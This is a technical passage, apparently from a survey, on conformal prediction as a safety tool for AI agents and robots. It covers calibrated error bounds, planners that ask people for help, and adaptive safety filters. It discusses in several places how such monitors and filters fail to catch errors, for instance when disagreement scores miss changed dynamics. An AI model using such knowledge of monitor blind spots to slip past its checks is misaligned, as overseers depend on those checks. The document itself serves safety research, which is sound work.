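A more modest goal is 90% coverage within each of a few groups. The agent could sort commands into those that only read files, those that create files and those that delete or overwrite them, and compute a separate threshold for each group. The earlier proof then applies within each group under two conditions from Zhu and colleagues: the groups are fixed without looking at the calibration errors, and the cases within each group are exchangeable. Each group also needs at least nine calibration cases for a finite 90% bound. If an agent has records of 200 commands and only five are deletions, the bound for deletions is infinite, so the user can see that the records can't support a 90% bound on what a deletion will do.

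Calibrating on harmful cases gives a guarantee closer to what a careful agent needs. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes a robot whose actions can cause a spill. The score for a sequence of actions is the highest spill probability the world model predicts along the rollout. The researchers choose a threshold so that the robot accepts a spill-causing sequence with probability at most $\alpha$.

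Suppose there are records of 99 sequences that caused spills, and the robot rejects any new sequence whose score is at least the 10th smallest of theirs. If a new spill-causing sequence is exchangeable with the recorded ones, the robot will accept it no more than 10% of the time. UNISafe and *SAFE* set their thresholds using familiar or successful runs, so they limited false alarms instead. A threshold based on spills does not limit false alarms. If the score could not distinguish spill-causing sequences from harmless ones, the robot would reject about 90% of the harmless ones too. This method also requires a collection of real or staged accidents. For file deletions, someone could produce these in disposable copies of a system.

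### Limiting the average loss

Conformal prediction counts every miss equally, whether the agent overlooks a log file or a thesis. *Conformal risk control* replaces the miss rate with the average of a loss that the user defines. Let $\lambda$ be a setting that makes the agent more cautious as it increases, and let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss in calibration case $i$, between 0 and a maximum $B$. The method chooses the smallest $\lambda$ for which

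$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n L_i(\lambda) + B\Big) \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is now the tolerated average loss. The added $B$ allows for the worst possible loss in the new case. As *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains, the expected loss in the new case is then at most $\alpha$, provided that the cases are exchangeable and that no loss ever increases as $\lambda$ increases.

In the cleanup example, a larger $\lambda$ could mean a longer list of files that the agent backs up before it runs a command. The loss is the value of any destroyed file that isn't on the list, up to $1,000. With a target of $20 and 99 calibration cases, the average loss in those cases has to be about $10 or less.

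Over 1,000 actions, a target of $20 permits $20,000 in losses, or twenty losses of the full $1,000. A target of $1 would permit only one such loss, but then $B/(n+1) \le \alpha$ requires at least 999 calibration cases. The method therefore handles rare disasters only if the agent has a lot of data and someone can set an upper limit on the loss.

The requirement that caution never increases the loss is also easy to violate. A cautious agent might avoid `rm` and use a move command instead, which could overwrite more files than `rm` would have deleted. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that without this requirement the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to $B$. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes one repair, which replaces each loss with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee, but if caution often increases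 the loss, the method may find no acceptable setting. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead relies on stability, which roughly means that adding one case hardly changes the chosen setting.

### An agent that picks its own cases

An agent that chooses actions by their predicted outcomes breaks exchangeability even if nothing else changes, because it tends to pick actions whose outcomes the model overestimates. Suppose it compares five equally good plans and has a 90% bound on how far the model overestimates each one. Since the plans are equally good, the agent picks the one with the largest overestimate. The bound holds for that plan only if it holds for all five, which has probability $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ if the errors are independent. With 20 plans, the probability falls to 12%.

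For a small, fixed number of candidates, the agent can divide the miss rate among them, as in the method for rollouts. Five candidates with a 2% miss rate each give 90% joint coverage, so the agent may choose freely among them. However, a 2% miss rate requires at least 49 calibration cases. Zhu and colleagues warn that the agent must not use the calibration errors to generate the candidates.

The agent can also calibrate on its own choices by letting the complete planner choose actions in many calibration situations, carrying them out somewhere safe, and recording the error in its prediction for each one. New choices are then exchangeable with the recorded ones as long as the planner and the environment stay the same. But using the resulting bound to choose actions changes the planner, so its new choices may no longer be exchangeable with the recorded ones. *Pixels to Proofs* keeps its planner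 within a region of latent space that contains most of the calibration states. This avoids unfamiliar states, but the guarantee still assumes that errors during planning are exchangeable with the calibration errors.

Zhu and colleagues also derive a bound that holds for every plan at once, however the agent selects it. The agent tries each action in each state many times and records what happens. By their formula, estimating every set of transition probabilities to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, takes about 250,000 trials even in a toy environment with 16 states and four actions. A real file system has far too many states to test this way.

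Weighting is cheaper when the shift is known. Tibshirani, Foygel Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration case a weight $w(x)$ equal to how much more common its situation is now than it was during calibration. The threshold becomes the smallest $q$ for which

$$\sum_{i:\,s_i \le q} w(x_i) \ge (1-\alpha)\Big[\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i) + w(x_{\text{new}})\Big]$$

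Suppose that 10 of 99 calibration commands were deletions and that all ten had larger errors than the other commands. Without weights, the threshold is the 90th-smallest error, which is the smallest deletion error. If deletions then rise from a tenth of the agent's commands to half, each deletion should count nine times as much as each command of any other kind. The threshold then rises to the ninth-smallest deletion error.

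This correction requires known weights. It also assumes *covariate shift*, which *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) defines as a change in how often each input occurs but not in the outcomes that follow from it. If a colleague starts storing results in `scratch`, the same input leads to a different outcome, and weighting doesn't help. (Methods that adjust the bound after each observed mistake can respond to such a change, though only after something has gone wrong.)

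A change in how often an agent chooses each action can be a covariate shift, because it doesn't change what the actions do. If the agent chooses at random with known probabilities, the weight is the action's current probability divided by its probability during calibration. For an action that the agent never took during calibration, this ratio and the bound are both infinite.

The correction becomes harder when each choice depends on what the agent learned from earlier ones. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, prove that conformal prediction can in theory be extended to any joint distribution. In outline, the method weights each possible ordering of the cases by its actual probability instead of treating all orderings as equally likely. With 100 cases there are about $10^{158}$ orderings, so the general method can't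 be computed in practice. Prinster and colleagues derive practical versions for covariate shifts that an agent causes by choosing its own data. They tested these on artificial optimization and learning problems, which are very different from acting on a file system.

*Conformal Policy Control* limits the shift instead of correcting for it afterwards. It uses data from a policy that people already consider safe to decide how far a new policy may depart from it while keeping the expected loss below a chosen level. For example, an agent could start by moving every unwanted file to the trash, and delete files permanently only as often as its records justify. Someone has to supply the safe policy, and a new policy that mostly takes actions the safe one never took would have little data to support it.

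## Planners that use conformal prediction to decide when to ask for help

A conformal set can contain possible actions instead of possible outcomes. A planner can then use the set's size to decide whether to act or ask a person for help.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, apparently the first system to use conformal prediction to decide when a robot that plans with a language model should ask for help. In the paper's main example, someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave", but a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. Microwaving the metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire.

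### Turning a plan into a multiple-choice question

At each decision, KnowNo works as follows.

1. The language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, and writes four possible next actions, A to D. The program adds a fifth option, E, for "an option not listed here".
2. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. Its probabilities for the five letters serve as the options' scores.
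3. The robot keeps every option whose probability reaches a cut-off.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person, who picks one of the remaining options or stops the robot.

Scoring the letters instead of whole sentences avoids a bias toward short actions. The probability of a sentence depends heavily on its length, so a short wrong action could score higher than a long right one.

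The usual conformal procedure sets the cut-off, using calibration tasks for which someone has recorded the intended action. Each task's score is 1 minus the probability of that action. If the target is 85% and the 85th smallest of 99 scores is 0.75, the cut-off is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

In the bowl example, suppose the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.55, the metal bowl 0.30, and two other actions 0.10 and 0.05. Two options reach the cut-off, so the robot asks which bowl the person wants. If the probabilities were 0.80, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03, only the first option would reach the cut-off, and the robot would act without asking. A higher target leads to more questions. If a target of 95% lowered the cut-off to 0.08, the robot would have to offer three options in the first case and two in the second.

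If the person always picks the intended option when the prediction set includes it, the robot can choose incorrectly only when the set omits it. The robot then chooses correctly in at least 85% of new tasks, if they resemble the calibration tasks.

### Tasks with several steps

For longer tasks, KnowNo calibrates on whole tasks, much as Cleaveland and colleagues calibrate on whole trajectories, and scores each one by its weakest step:

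$$\hat f(\text{task}) = \min_t \hat f(x_t)_{y_t}$$

Here $\hat f(x_t)_{y_t}$ is the probability the model gave to the intended action $y_t$ in situation $x_t$. If the intended actions in three steps had probabilities of 0.80, 0.35 and 0.60, the task's score is the lowest of them, 0.35. The robot uses the resulting cut-off at every step. The intended actions all pass the cut-off exactly when the one with the lowest probability passes, so the 85% now applies to the whole task.

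The calibration records are based on the assumption that every earlier step went right, which won't always be true of a real robot. The guarantee still holds, because the robot is on the right path until its first miss, and after a miss the task counts as failed anyway. But a long task has more chances to include a low probability, which lowers the cut-off and makes the robot ask more often.

### What KnowNo achieved in 2023

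Ren and colleagues mostly used PaLM-2L, a Google model. In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls, following instructions with vague phrases such as "a few blocks". Overall, KnowNo's success rate stayed closer to the 85% target than those of the other five methods.

Ren and colleagues also ran two tests on real robots. In one, an arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly unknown preferences, with a target of 75%. In the other, a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. The comparison method, Simple Set, adds options from most to least probable until their total probability passes a chosen level. They set that level so that both methods would plan equally well.

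| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting, never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Calibration reduced how often the planner asked for help by 14 percentage points in both tests, but KnowNo still asked at least once in 92% of the sorting tasks and asked in 67% of the kitchen tasks. Its top option alone would have been right in 62% of the kitchen tasks, so many of the answers can't have changed its choice.

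With a weaker model, KnowNo asks for help more often, but the guarantee still holds. GPT-3.5 was biased towards the answer letters D and E, yet in a test without the robot, 87% of the plans were still right because KnowNo asked for help in 86% of tasks.

The success rate also combines tasks in which a person made the choice with tasks in which the robot acted alone. In the kitchen, 13% of plans were wrong, and the robot acted without asking in 33% of tasks. A missing option is fairly harmless when the robot asks, since the person can stop the robot. But if all the wrong plans came from tasks in which the robot didn't ask, it was wrong in 39% of them. The guarantee allows this, because misses can be concentrated among the choices the robot makes alone, just as they can among the revisions adopted in *Dual-Frontier*.

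### Fewer questions for the same target

Later work mostly tries to lower the *help rate*, the share of steps at which the robot asks a person.

In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) had a language model explain why the known right answers to 400 tasks were right. For a new task, the planner retrieves the three most similar explanations, uses them to reason about the options, and then applies KnowNo's procedure. Liang and colleagues report fewer needless questions at the same guaranteed success rate.

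Their way of scoring planners is useful in its own right. The *overstep rate* is the share of the robot's confident choices that are wrong, which KnowNo's guarantee does not bound. The *overask rate* is the share of unambiguous tasks in which the robot asks for help. They also count questions that include unsuitable options. If someone wants a soda and the robot offers Coke, Sprite or an apple, the question still counts as a success under the ordinary success rate because the intended drink is in the set.

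A different approach is to give the language model less to plan. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2023) do this in *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models*. Their planner, HERACLEs, takes missions written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events. For example, "deliver the pen, but only after an apple or a drink" becomes

$$\Diamond \pi_{\text{pen}} \wedge \big(\neg \pi_{\text{pen}}\; \mathcal{U}\; (\pi_{\text{apple}} \vee \pi_{\text{drink}})\big)$$

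where $\Diamond$ means "eventually" and $\mathcal{U}$ means "until". A conventional planning program chooses the next delivery, and the language model only has to work out the moves for that one.

With Llama 3-8B and a target of 90%, HERACLEs produced the right plan in 91% of missions and asked a user for help at 20% of steps. KnowNo, which got the whole mission in ordinary language, asked at 67% of steps. A test with Llama 2-13B supports the explanation that smaller subtasks reduce requests for help. The help rate was 10% when the formula listed four deliveries separately and 85% when it treated them as a single subtask.

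Unlike the question about the bowl, most of these questions arose because the planner was weak, not because the mission was unclear. Better models should need less of this kind of help, and with GPT-3.5, HERACLEs asked at under 3% of steps for a target of 95%. But a better planner would still have to ask which bowl the user meant.

HERACLEs also needs someone to write the formula. *ConformalNL2LTL*, by Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), translates ordinary instructions into such formulas, also with a conformal guarantee. When its language model is uncertain, it queries a second model before the user, which reduced the share of formulas that needed the user's help from 36.5% to 4%. Using both methods together weakens the overall guarantee. If translation and planning can each go wrong in up to 5% of missions, the whole chain can go wrong in up to 10%.

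The number of possible joint actions grows exponentially with the number of robots. In the tests in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024), each robot has 28 possible actions, so two robots have 784 joint actions and fifteen have about $5\times10^{21}$. The paper's planner, S-ATLAS, has the robots choose one after another, each with the earlier choices in its prompt, and treats the whole sequence of choices as one long task. In 110 simulated household missions with up to 15 robots, the planner used GPT-3.5. With a target of 90% correct plans, 94.6% were correct, and the planner asked a person for help at 4.4% of decisions. With a target of 95%, 96.6% were correct, and it asked for help at 8.1% of decisions.

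In an optional step of S-ATLAS, an unsure robot can make the team choose again in a different order before it asks a person, in the hope that every set then contains only one action. Wang and colleagues argue that the guarantee still holds if the order also varies in the calibration tasks. But the step looks risky because coverage is an average over all sets, including the large ones that would have led to a question. If the team keeps trying until only small sets remain, those sets could have lower coverage than the average. The main tests left this step out.

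Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, instead train the language model to produce smaller sets. They add a penalty to the ordinary training loss. For each training example it is

$$\mathbf 1(p_y \ge \delta)\,\max(p_{\text{rival}} - \delta,\, 0)$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the right action, $p_{\text{rival}}$ that of the strongest wrong one, and $\delta$ the cut-off. In the bowl example the plastic bowl passes and the metal bowl exceeds the cut-off by 0.05, so the penalty is 0.05. There is no penalty when the right action misses the cut-off, because the model then needs to learn the right answer first. (In practice a smooth curve replaces the sharp step at $\delta$.) The training program recalculates the cut-off as the model changes.

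They tested this on a one-billion-parameter model that moved objects around a small grid, with six possible actions and a target of 95%. The untrained model needed help at every step. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the help rate to 12.7%, and the new penalty lowered it to 9.7%. In both cases, 98.7% of the plans were right. Most of the reduction in help came from ordinary fine-tuning, though the penalty raised the share of missions in which the model asked no questions from 41% to 50%.

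### The intended action and its consequences

All these planners calibrate whether the set contains the action that the user intended. None of the guarantees covers what that action will do.

Suppose a user tells an agent to delete `scratch`, and the model gives "delete `scratch`" a probability of 0.92. The prediction set contains only that action, so the agent carries it out. If the folder held a colleague's results, they are gone. A calibration record would still count this as a success, because it contains the intended action and not what the action did. The test set by Liang and colleagues includes an even plainer case, the unambiguous instruction "place a metal bowl in the microwave". A prediction set with only that action would match the instruction perfectly.

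The gap was smaller in the kitchen test, where KnowNo planned correctly in 87% of tasks but completed only 76%, below the target of 85%. About one in eight correct plans apparently failed when the robot carried them out. Ren and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes successful execution. The guarantees for HERACLEs and S-ATLAS make the same assumption, and their success rates count plans that match the correct one, so they don't measure outcomes.

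Wang and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for HERACLEs as future work. The planner would multiply the language model's score for an action by an estimate of how likely the robot is to succeed at it from its current position, and then calibrate the product. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a planner that uses such a product, with a dynamics model that predicts the state after each action, but it picks the action with the highest product and doesn't calibrate a cut-off. An estimate of success also covers only some of an action's consequences, since a deletion can succeed and still destroy the wrong data.

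To cover consequences, the calibration cases would have to include them. For each task, someone would record the intended action, carry it out in a safe copy of the system, and record what happened. One could then give each case the score

$$R = \max\big(1 - p(\text{intended action}),\; 1 - p(\text{true outcome} \mid \text{intended action})\big)$$

where the second probability comes from the world model. If the 90th smallest of 99 scores is 0.8, the agent keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.2 and, for each of these, every outcome with a predicted probability of at least 0.2. Under the usual conditions, the sets contain both the intended action and its true outcome at least 90% of the time. The agent would go ahead only if one action remained and none of its remaining outcomes was unacceptable.

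None of the planners in this section does this. JEPA-Shield, the parking system with a calibrated tube around its predicted path, covers the other half of the problem, since it bounds the vehicle's motion but takes the goal as given. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey from September 2026, also treats the feasibility of a plan and the need for assistance as two things to estimate. A joint guarantee would still be only marginal, meaning that it would hold on average across cases rather than in each one.

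Asking the user also helps less with predicting an action's consequences than with clarifying a request. Users know which bowl they meant, but they may not know what is in `scratch`.

### When the assumptions fail

The right action may not be among the options. KnowNo can handle this with its option E, "not listed", if calibration included such cases. Option E is then the right answer, and the person supplies the action. The guarantee still holds, but the robot becomes less useful. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write four joint actions for a team of robots, at least one was valid in 95% of steps for one robot, 48% for three and 20% for ten. Longer lists hardly helped. S-ATLAS avoids the problem by considering all 28 actions for each robot, but nobody can list every command that an agent might run on a computer.

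New tasks may also differ from the calibration tasks. Suppose 80% of the calibration tasks are easy, with a miss rate of 4%, and 20% are hard, with a miss rate of 34%. The overall miss rate is 10%. If the proportions reverse after deployment, it rises to 28%, with no sign of the change in the robot's sets. A shift can do less harm than this. CoFineLLM still planned 98.1% of 80 missions correctly on a different grid with unfamiliar objects, using its old cut-off, although the guarantee no longer applied. Recalibration is at least fairly quick for simple robots. Ren and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to label 400 single-step examples, and four hours for multi-step ones.

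Finally, the person may answer wrongly. In the kitchen test, a person who got 5% of the answers wrong would have lowered KnowNo's success rate by at most about 3 percentage points. In a task with ten questions, the same person would answer them all correctly only 60% of the time, if the mistakes are independent. People who have to answer a question in nearly every task may also stop reading carefully. Even a correct answer may not prevent harm. If the planner asks whether to delete `scratch` or empty the trash, a user who doesn't know about the colleague's results may well choose `scratch`, and the planner will record a success.

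## Adjusting error bounds from mistakes observed while acting

KnowNo and its successors set their cut-off once and keep it, even if the new tasks are harder than the calibration tasks. But an agent usually sees what its actions did, so it can correct its error bound as it goes. The standard method, from *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021), widens the bound after a miss and narrows it a little after a hit. Its guarantee doesn't require exchangeability.

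### The update rule

Split conformal prediction uses a fixed percentile of past errors, such as the 80th for a tolerated miss rate of 20%. Adaptive conformal inference lets the percentile move. At step $t$ the bound uses the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of past errors, and once the outcome is known, the agent updates

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

where $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the true outcome fell outside the bound and 0 if it fell inside.

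Suppose $\alpha = 0.2$, $\eta = 0.05$, and $\alpha_1 = 0.2$. Each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, so after a miss on the first step, the next bound uses the 84th percentile instead of the 80th. Each hit raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.01. Four hits cancel one miss, so $\alpha_t$ stays level only if the agent misses one time in five. The bound includes every possible outcome if $\alpha_t$ drops below 0, and none if it rises above 1.

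The proof is short. When $\alpha_t$ is below 0 the agent can't miss, so $\alpha_t$ has to rise again, and above 1 it has to fall. It therefore always stays between $-\eta$ and $1+\eta$. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \mathrm{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\eta\,T}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Big|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\Big| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1\}+\eta}{\eta\,T}$$

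With the settings above, the right-hand side is $17/T$. After 100 steps, this guarantees only that the observed miss rate is within 17 percentage points of the target. After 1,000 steps, the guarantee tightens to 1.7 points.

The 17 points, though, apply when the agent misses too rarely because its bounds are too wide, which is harmless. The first equation gives a tighter limit on too many misses. Since $\alpha_{T+1}$ is at least −0.05, the agent can never exceed its 20% allowance by more than 5 misses, however long it runs. That is at most 25 misses in 100 steps and 205 in 1,000.

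The argument doesn't depend on the world model or the environment, so it would hold even if an adversary picked the outcomes. But bounds that carry no information can satisfy the same guarantee. Suppose the agent's finite bounds always miss. Then $\alpha_t$ falls until the bound includes everything, four hits with that bound bring $\alpha_t$ back to 0, the next finite bound misses, and the cycle repeats. The miss rate settles at exactly 20%. Gibbs and Candès warn of a milder version, in which a large step size makes the bounds swing between too narrow and too wide. They used a step size of 0.005, which makes the bounds steadier but slower to react. With their target of 10%, this step size allows up to 21 misses beyond the target.

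The first test of the method was to predict Joe Biden's votes in about 3,000 counties in the 2020 US presidential election. The counties were ordered by time zone, which is roughly the order in which results arrive on election night. A fixed bound, meant to contain the true value 90% of the time, did so much less often whenever the sequence reached a new time zone, while the adaptive bound stayed close to 90% throughout. The second test was to predict the volatility of share prices, measured as the square of each day's relative price change. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the adaptive bound maintained its coverage during the 2008 financial crisis, but the fixed one did not. In both tests the true value arrived after every prediction, which the method requires.

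### Which error to track

An agent has to choose which error to use when updating its bounds, and two robot safety filters from 2026 use different ones. Both switch to a backup policy when the planned action looks unsafe, as does UNISafe, the disagreement-based filter from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters*.

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, track the error in the safety estimate. Their filter, ACoFi, has a learned function $Q(y,u)$ that estimates how safe action $u$ is in latent state $y$. After the action, the filter uses the new state to compute a target for that estimate:

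$$R_t = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(y_t) + \gamma \min\{\ell(y_t),\, V(y_{t+1})\}$$

Here $\ell$ measures how far a state is from failure, $V$ is the learned safety value of the new state, and $\gamma$ is just below 1. The error is $\max\{Q - R_t, 0\}$, so only overestimates of safety count. If $Q$ was 3 and the target $R_t$ is 1, the error is 2. Errors like this increase the margin the filter requires before the controller can act. A wrong prediction about the color of a distant wall doesn't matter, because it leaves the safety value unchanged.

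The weakness is that ACoFi checks a learned function against itself, since $V$ is the highest value of $Q$ over all actions. If the function rates a dangerous path as safe both before and after the step, the error is zero.

In simulated 1,000-step runs in which a car had to reach goals while avoiding obstacles, ACoFi reduced the average number of unsafe steps from 140 with a fixed threshold to 36 at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 20 at $\alpha = 0.1$. But Huriot and colleagues counted a step as unsafe when the learned $V$ was too low, not when the car hit something, and their guarantee also concerns the learned $V$. Both filters also reduced the number of goals the car reached per run, from 5.9 without a filter to 1.2 with the fixed threshold and between 0.8 and 1.3 with ACoFi.

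Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, track the world model's prediction error directly. At each step, their filter works as follows.

1. Turn the new camera images into a latent state $z_t$ and measure its distance from the predicted one, $e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t\rVert$.
2. Use adaptive conformal inference to turn the errors so far into a radius $q_{t+1}$, but never let it exceed a maximum $q_{\max}$.
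3. Predict the next latent state $\hat z_{t+1}$ for the action that the controller proposes.
4. Search all latent states within the radius for the one with the lowest safety value:
$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min_{\lVert z - \hat z_{t+1}\rVert \,\le\, \min(q_{t+1},\,q_{\max})} V(z)$$
5. If this worst value is too low, let the backup policy act instead.

The filter allows for the world model being wrong again by an amount similar to its past errors, in the worst possible direction. If the model has been accurate, the radius is small and the filter rarely interferes.

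### A car that moves faster than in training

Cao and Bansal first tried this on a simulated car that has to steer around an obstacle. They trained the world model on 1,500 trajectories, then added a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast as it did in training.

When the car entered the slippery zone at step 10, UNISafe's disagreement score hardly changed, and it stayed below the alarm threshold until the car hit the obstacle. Cao and Bansal mapped the score over positions and headings and found no noticeable difference between the inside and the outside of the zone. The zone looked familiar but changed how the car moved. All the networks had learned from trajectories without a slippery zone, so they presumably all predicted the old speed.

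The car also crashed under ACoFi. ACoFi's error stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because its target value indicated that the path was getting safer. When the radius was based on observed prediction error instead, that error rose sharply as soon as the car moved too far. This increased the radius and lowered the worst-case safety value, so the backup policy steered the car away in time.

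This is a single illustrated run in a scenario that Cao and Bansal designed to expose weaknesses in competing methods, so it shows that the failure is possible but not how common it is. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* reports a similar failure in a driving simulator. The world model's rollouts lost track of obstacles, and ensemble disagreement detected these failures with an AUROC of 0.52.

An uncertainty score can respond to changed rules if the model's input includes recent steps. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, trained a world model only on normal runs, giving it a window of recent images, positions and actions. When they reduced or removed the friction of an object being pushed by a simulated robot, the model's predicted uncertainty generally rose. The change in friction appears in that window only after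 the object has slid further than usual, so this warning also comes after the first unexpected movement. Their monitor can use either this score or the observed prediction error.

### A vase and a tomato

The second test by Cao and Bansal used a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. They ran it with the world model's ordinary errors and then under two kinds of shift. In one, they changed the length of each predicted step from 0.1 seconds to 0.05 or 0.2. In the other, they fed the model camera images up to four steps old.

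Without a shift, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and about as many successes as the others. Under the shifts, it had the most successes and far fewer failures than ACoFi or a filter with no adaptation. UNISafe had the fewest failures under the shifts, but the arm often stalled without finishing. Its disagreement score had been too low to trigger the alarm in the slippery zone, but under the shifts it repeatedly crossed the alarm threshold. Cao and Bansal suggest that the arm's more varied movements and contacts make the networks disagree more often.

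Which result is better depends on how bad a failure is. If breaking the vase is much worse than leaving the task unfinished, UNISafe did better here, because a stalled arm leaves the vase standing.

Cao and Bansal tested four filters on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. They replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings with each filter under each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. With ordinary recordings, all four filters rescued many of the failed attempts. When the recorded movement suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, only UNISafe and the new filter still rescued many. When the camera images were ten steps (two thirds of a second) old, the best of the other three filters rescued half as many attempts as the new filter.

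This is good evidence that observed error can reveal problems that disagreement misses. But the test is small, since half of at most 20 rescues is a difference of at most ten. The condition also favors the new filter, because old images directly increase the mismatch between prediction and observation that the filter measures. The recordings kept playing regardless of the situation, so UNISafe had no chance to stall.

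The formal guarantee for the tomato task is very weak. With probability at least 75%, the prediction error exceeds the radius in at most 45% of steps, plus the start-up term of $17/T$. This assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, which may not hold once the filter takes over and makes movements that the calibration runs don't contain. Cao and Bansal call their method reactive and claim no formal guarantee of safety.

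For an agent on a computer, the main difficulty is observing what its actions changed. In the ServiceNow example, the agent saw a message that the assignment had succeeded, but none of the changes that background workflows made. A prediction of success matches that message, so the update would count the prediction as correct and narrow the next bound. To learn from this kind of mistake, the agent would need a list of every actual change, like the one that Zhong and colleagues' file system provides.

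### A wrong model or a bad camera

Dreamer models already compute a measure of how far an observation departs from the prediction. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, turned it into an alarm for sudden, permanent changes in the environment. The measure, called *surprise*, is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[p(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_t)\big]$$

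where $h_t$ is the model's summary of the past and $x_t$ is the new image. Surprise is near zero if the image adds nothing to what the model had already predicted from the past. The alarm goes off when surprise exceeds a limit that the model computes by repeating the estimate with an empty history $h_0$:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[p(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_0)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[p(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_0,x_t)\big]$$

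This limit measures how much information the image gives a model that has no history. Using it avoids tuning a threshold, which would require some idea of what changes to expect.

With the DreamerV2 world model, the alarm had a false positive rate of at most 1% in every unchanged environment. It detected some real changes much faster than others. When cars became invisible in the video game *Freeway*, it went off at once. It took an average of 46 steps to detect changed gravity in *Seaquest*, and 113 to detect stronger damping in the joints of a four-legged robot. A delay that long does little harm in simulation, but an agent that deletes files could do a lot of damage in 113 steps.

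After an alarm, the agent still has to decide whether its model or its sensors are at fault. Cao and Bansal's filter treats the observation as correct and makes the agent rely less on the model. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, by Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, instead relies on the model and discards suspect observations. When their DreamerV3 agent has several sensors, it looks for the combination that produces the least surprise and ignores the rest. When it has only one camera, it rejects any image that the model reconstructs unusually badly and continues on the model's predictions until an acceptable image arrives.

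This works well when the sensors really are faulty. In simulated driving, the agent kept earning high rewards as more of its sensors failed. The researchers also applied the single-camera version to Cosmos, NVIDIA's video-generating world model. With distorted input, the average quality score of the generated video rose from 0.755 to 0.810.

In the slippery zone, though, choosing sensors by low surprise could be dangerous. A camera that correctly shows the car too far ahead produces high surprise, while a sensor that barely registers the car's position produces little, so the agent might discard the camera that reveals the problem. The single-camera check is safer because it evaluates each image without the history, so a sharp picture of the car in an unexpected place would probably pass. Agents on computers rarely face this risk. If `ls` lists a file the agent didn't expect, the listing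 is almost certainly right.

### The first irreversible action

All these methods learn from errors that the agent has already made. This is enough when the agent can still change course after its first mistake, as the car did in the slippery zone, but not when a single command does all the damage.

An adaptive method has no feedback before the first step, so it needs another source for its starting bound. ACoFi starts with no safety margin for its own errors, and Huriot and colleagues advise that the first action should ideally be safe. Cao and Bansal start with the largest radius, $q_{\max}$, which they calculate from recorded trajectories. This choice is more careful, but the initial protection comes from ordinary conformal calibration and holds only if the new situation resembles the recorded ones.

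Experience can make the agent's error bound for `scratch` less reliable. If the folder held only temporary files for a year, the agent has a long record of small errors, so its bound is narrow. The agent is therefore least cautious in the week when a colleague's results first appear there.

A stricter target doesn't prevent the first miss either. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and the same step size, one miss lowers $\alpha_t$ from 0.01 to about −0.04, and the next 79 bounds include every possible outcome. A sensible agent would refuse to delete anything while the bounds are this wide. But each of these bounds counts as a hit whatever happens, so $\alpha_t$ rises back to 0 during the refusals, and the agent may then delete again without having learned anything.

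Keeping a separate $\alpha_t$ for deletions would at least stop accurate predictions about harmless commands from narrowing the bound for dangerous ones. But if only 5 of 200 commands are deletions, the five extra misses allowed at $\alpha = 0.2$ mean the guarantee would hold even if every deletion's outcome fell outside its bound.

### Small trials that the agent can undo

An agent can limit the harm from its first mistake by starting with a reversible or more cautious version of the action. Before deleting the folder `scratch`, the agent could rename it and watch for a day. If a program that stores results there starts to report errors, the prediction "nobody needs this folder" was wrong, and the agent can restore the old name. A robot could similarly push a block by a millimeter before pulling it out, or drive slowly for the first meter on a new floor.

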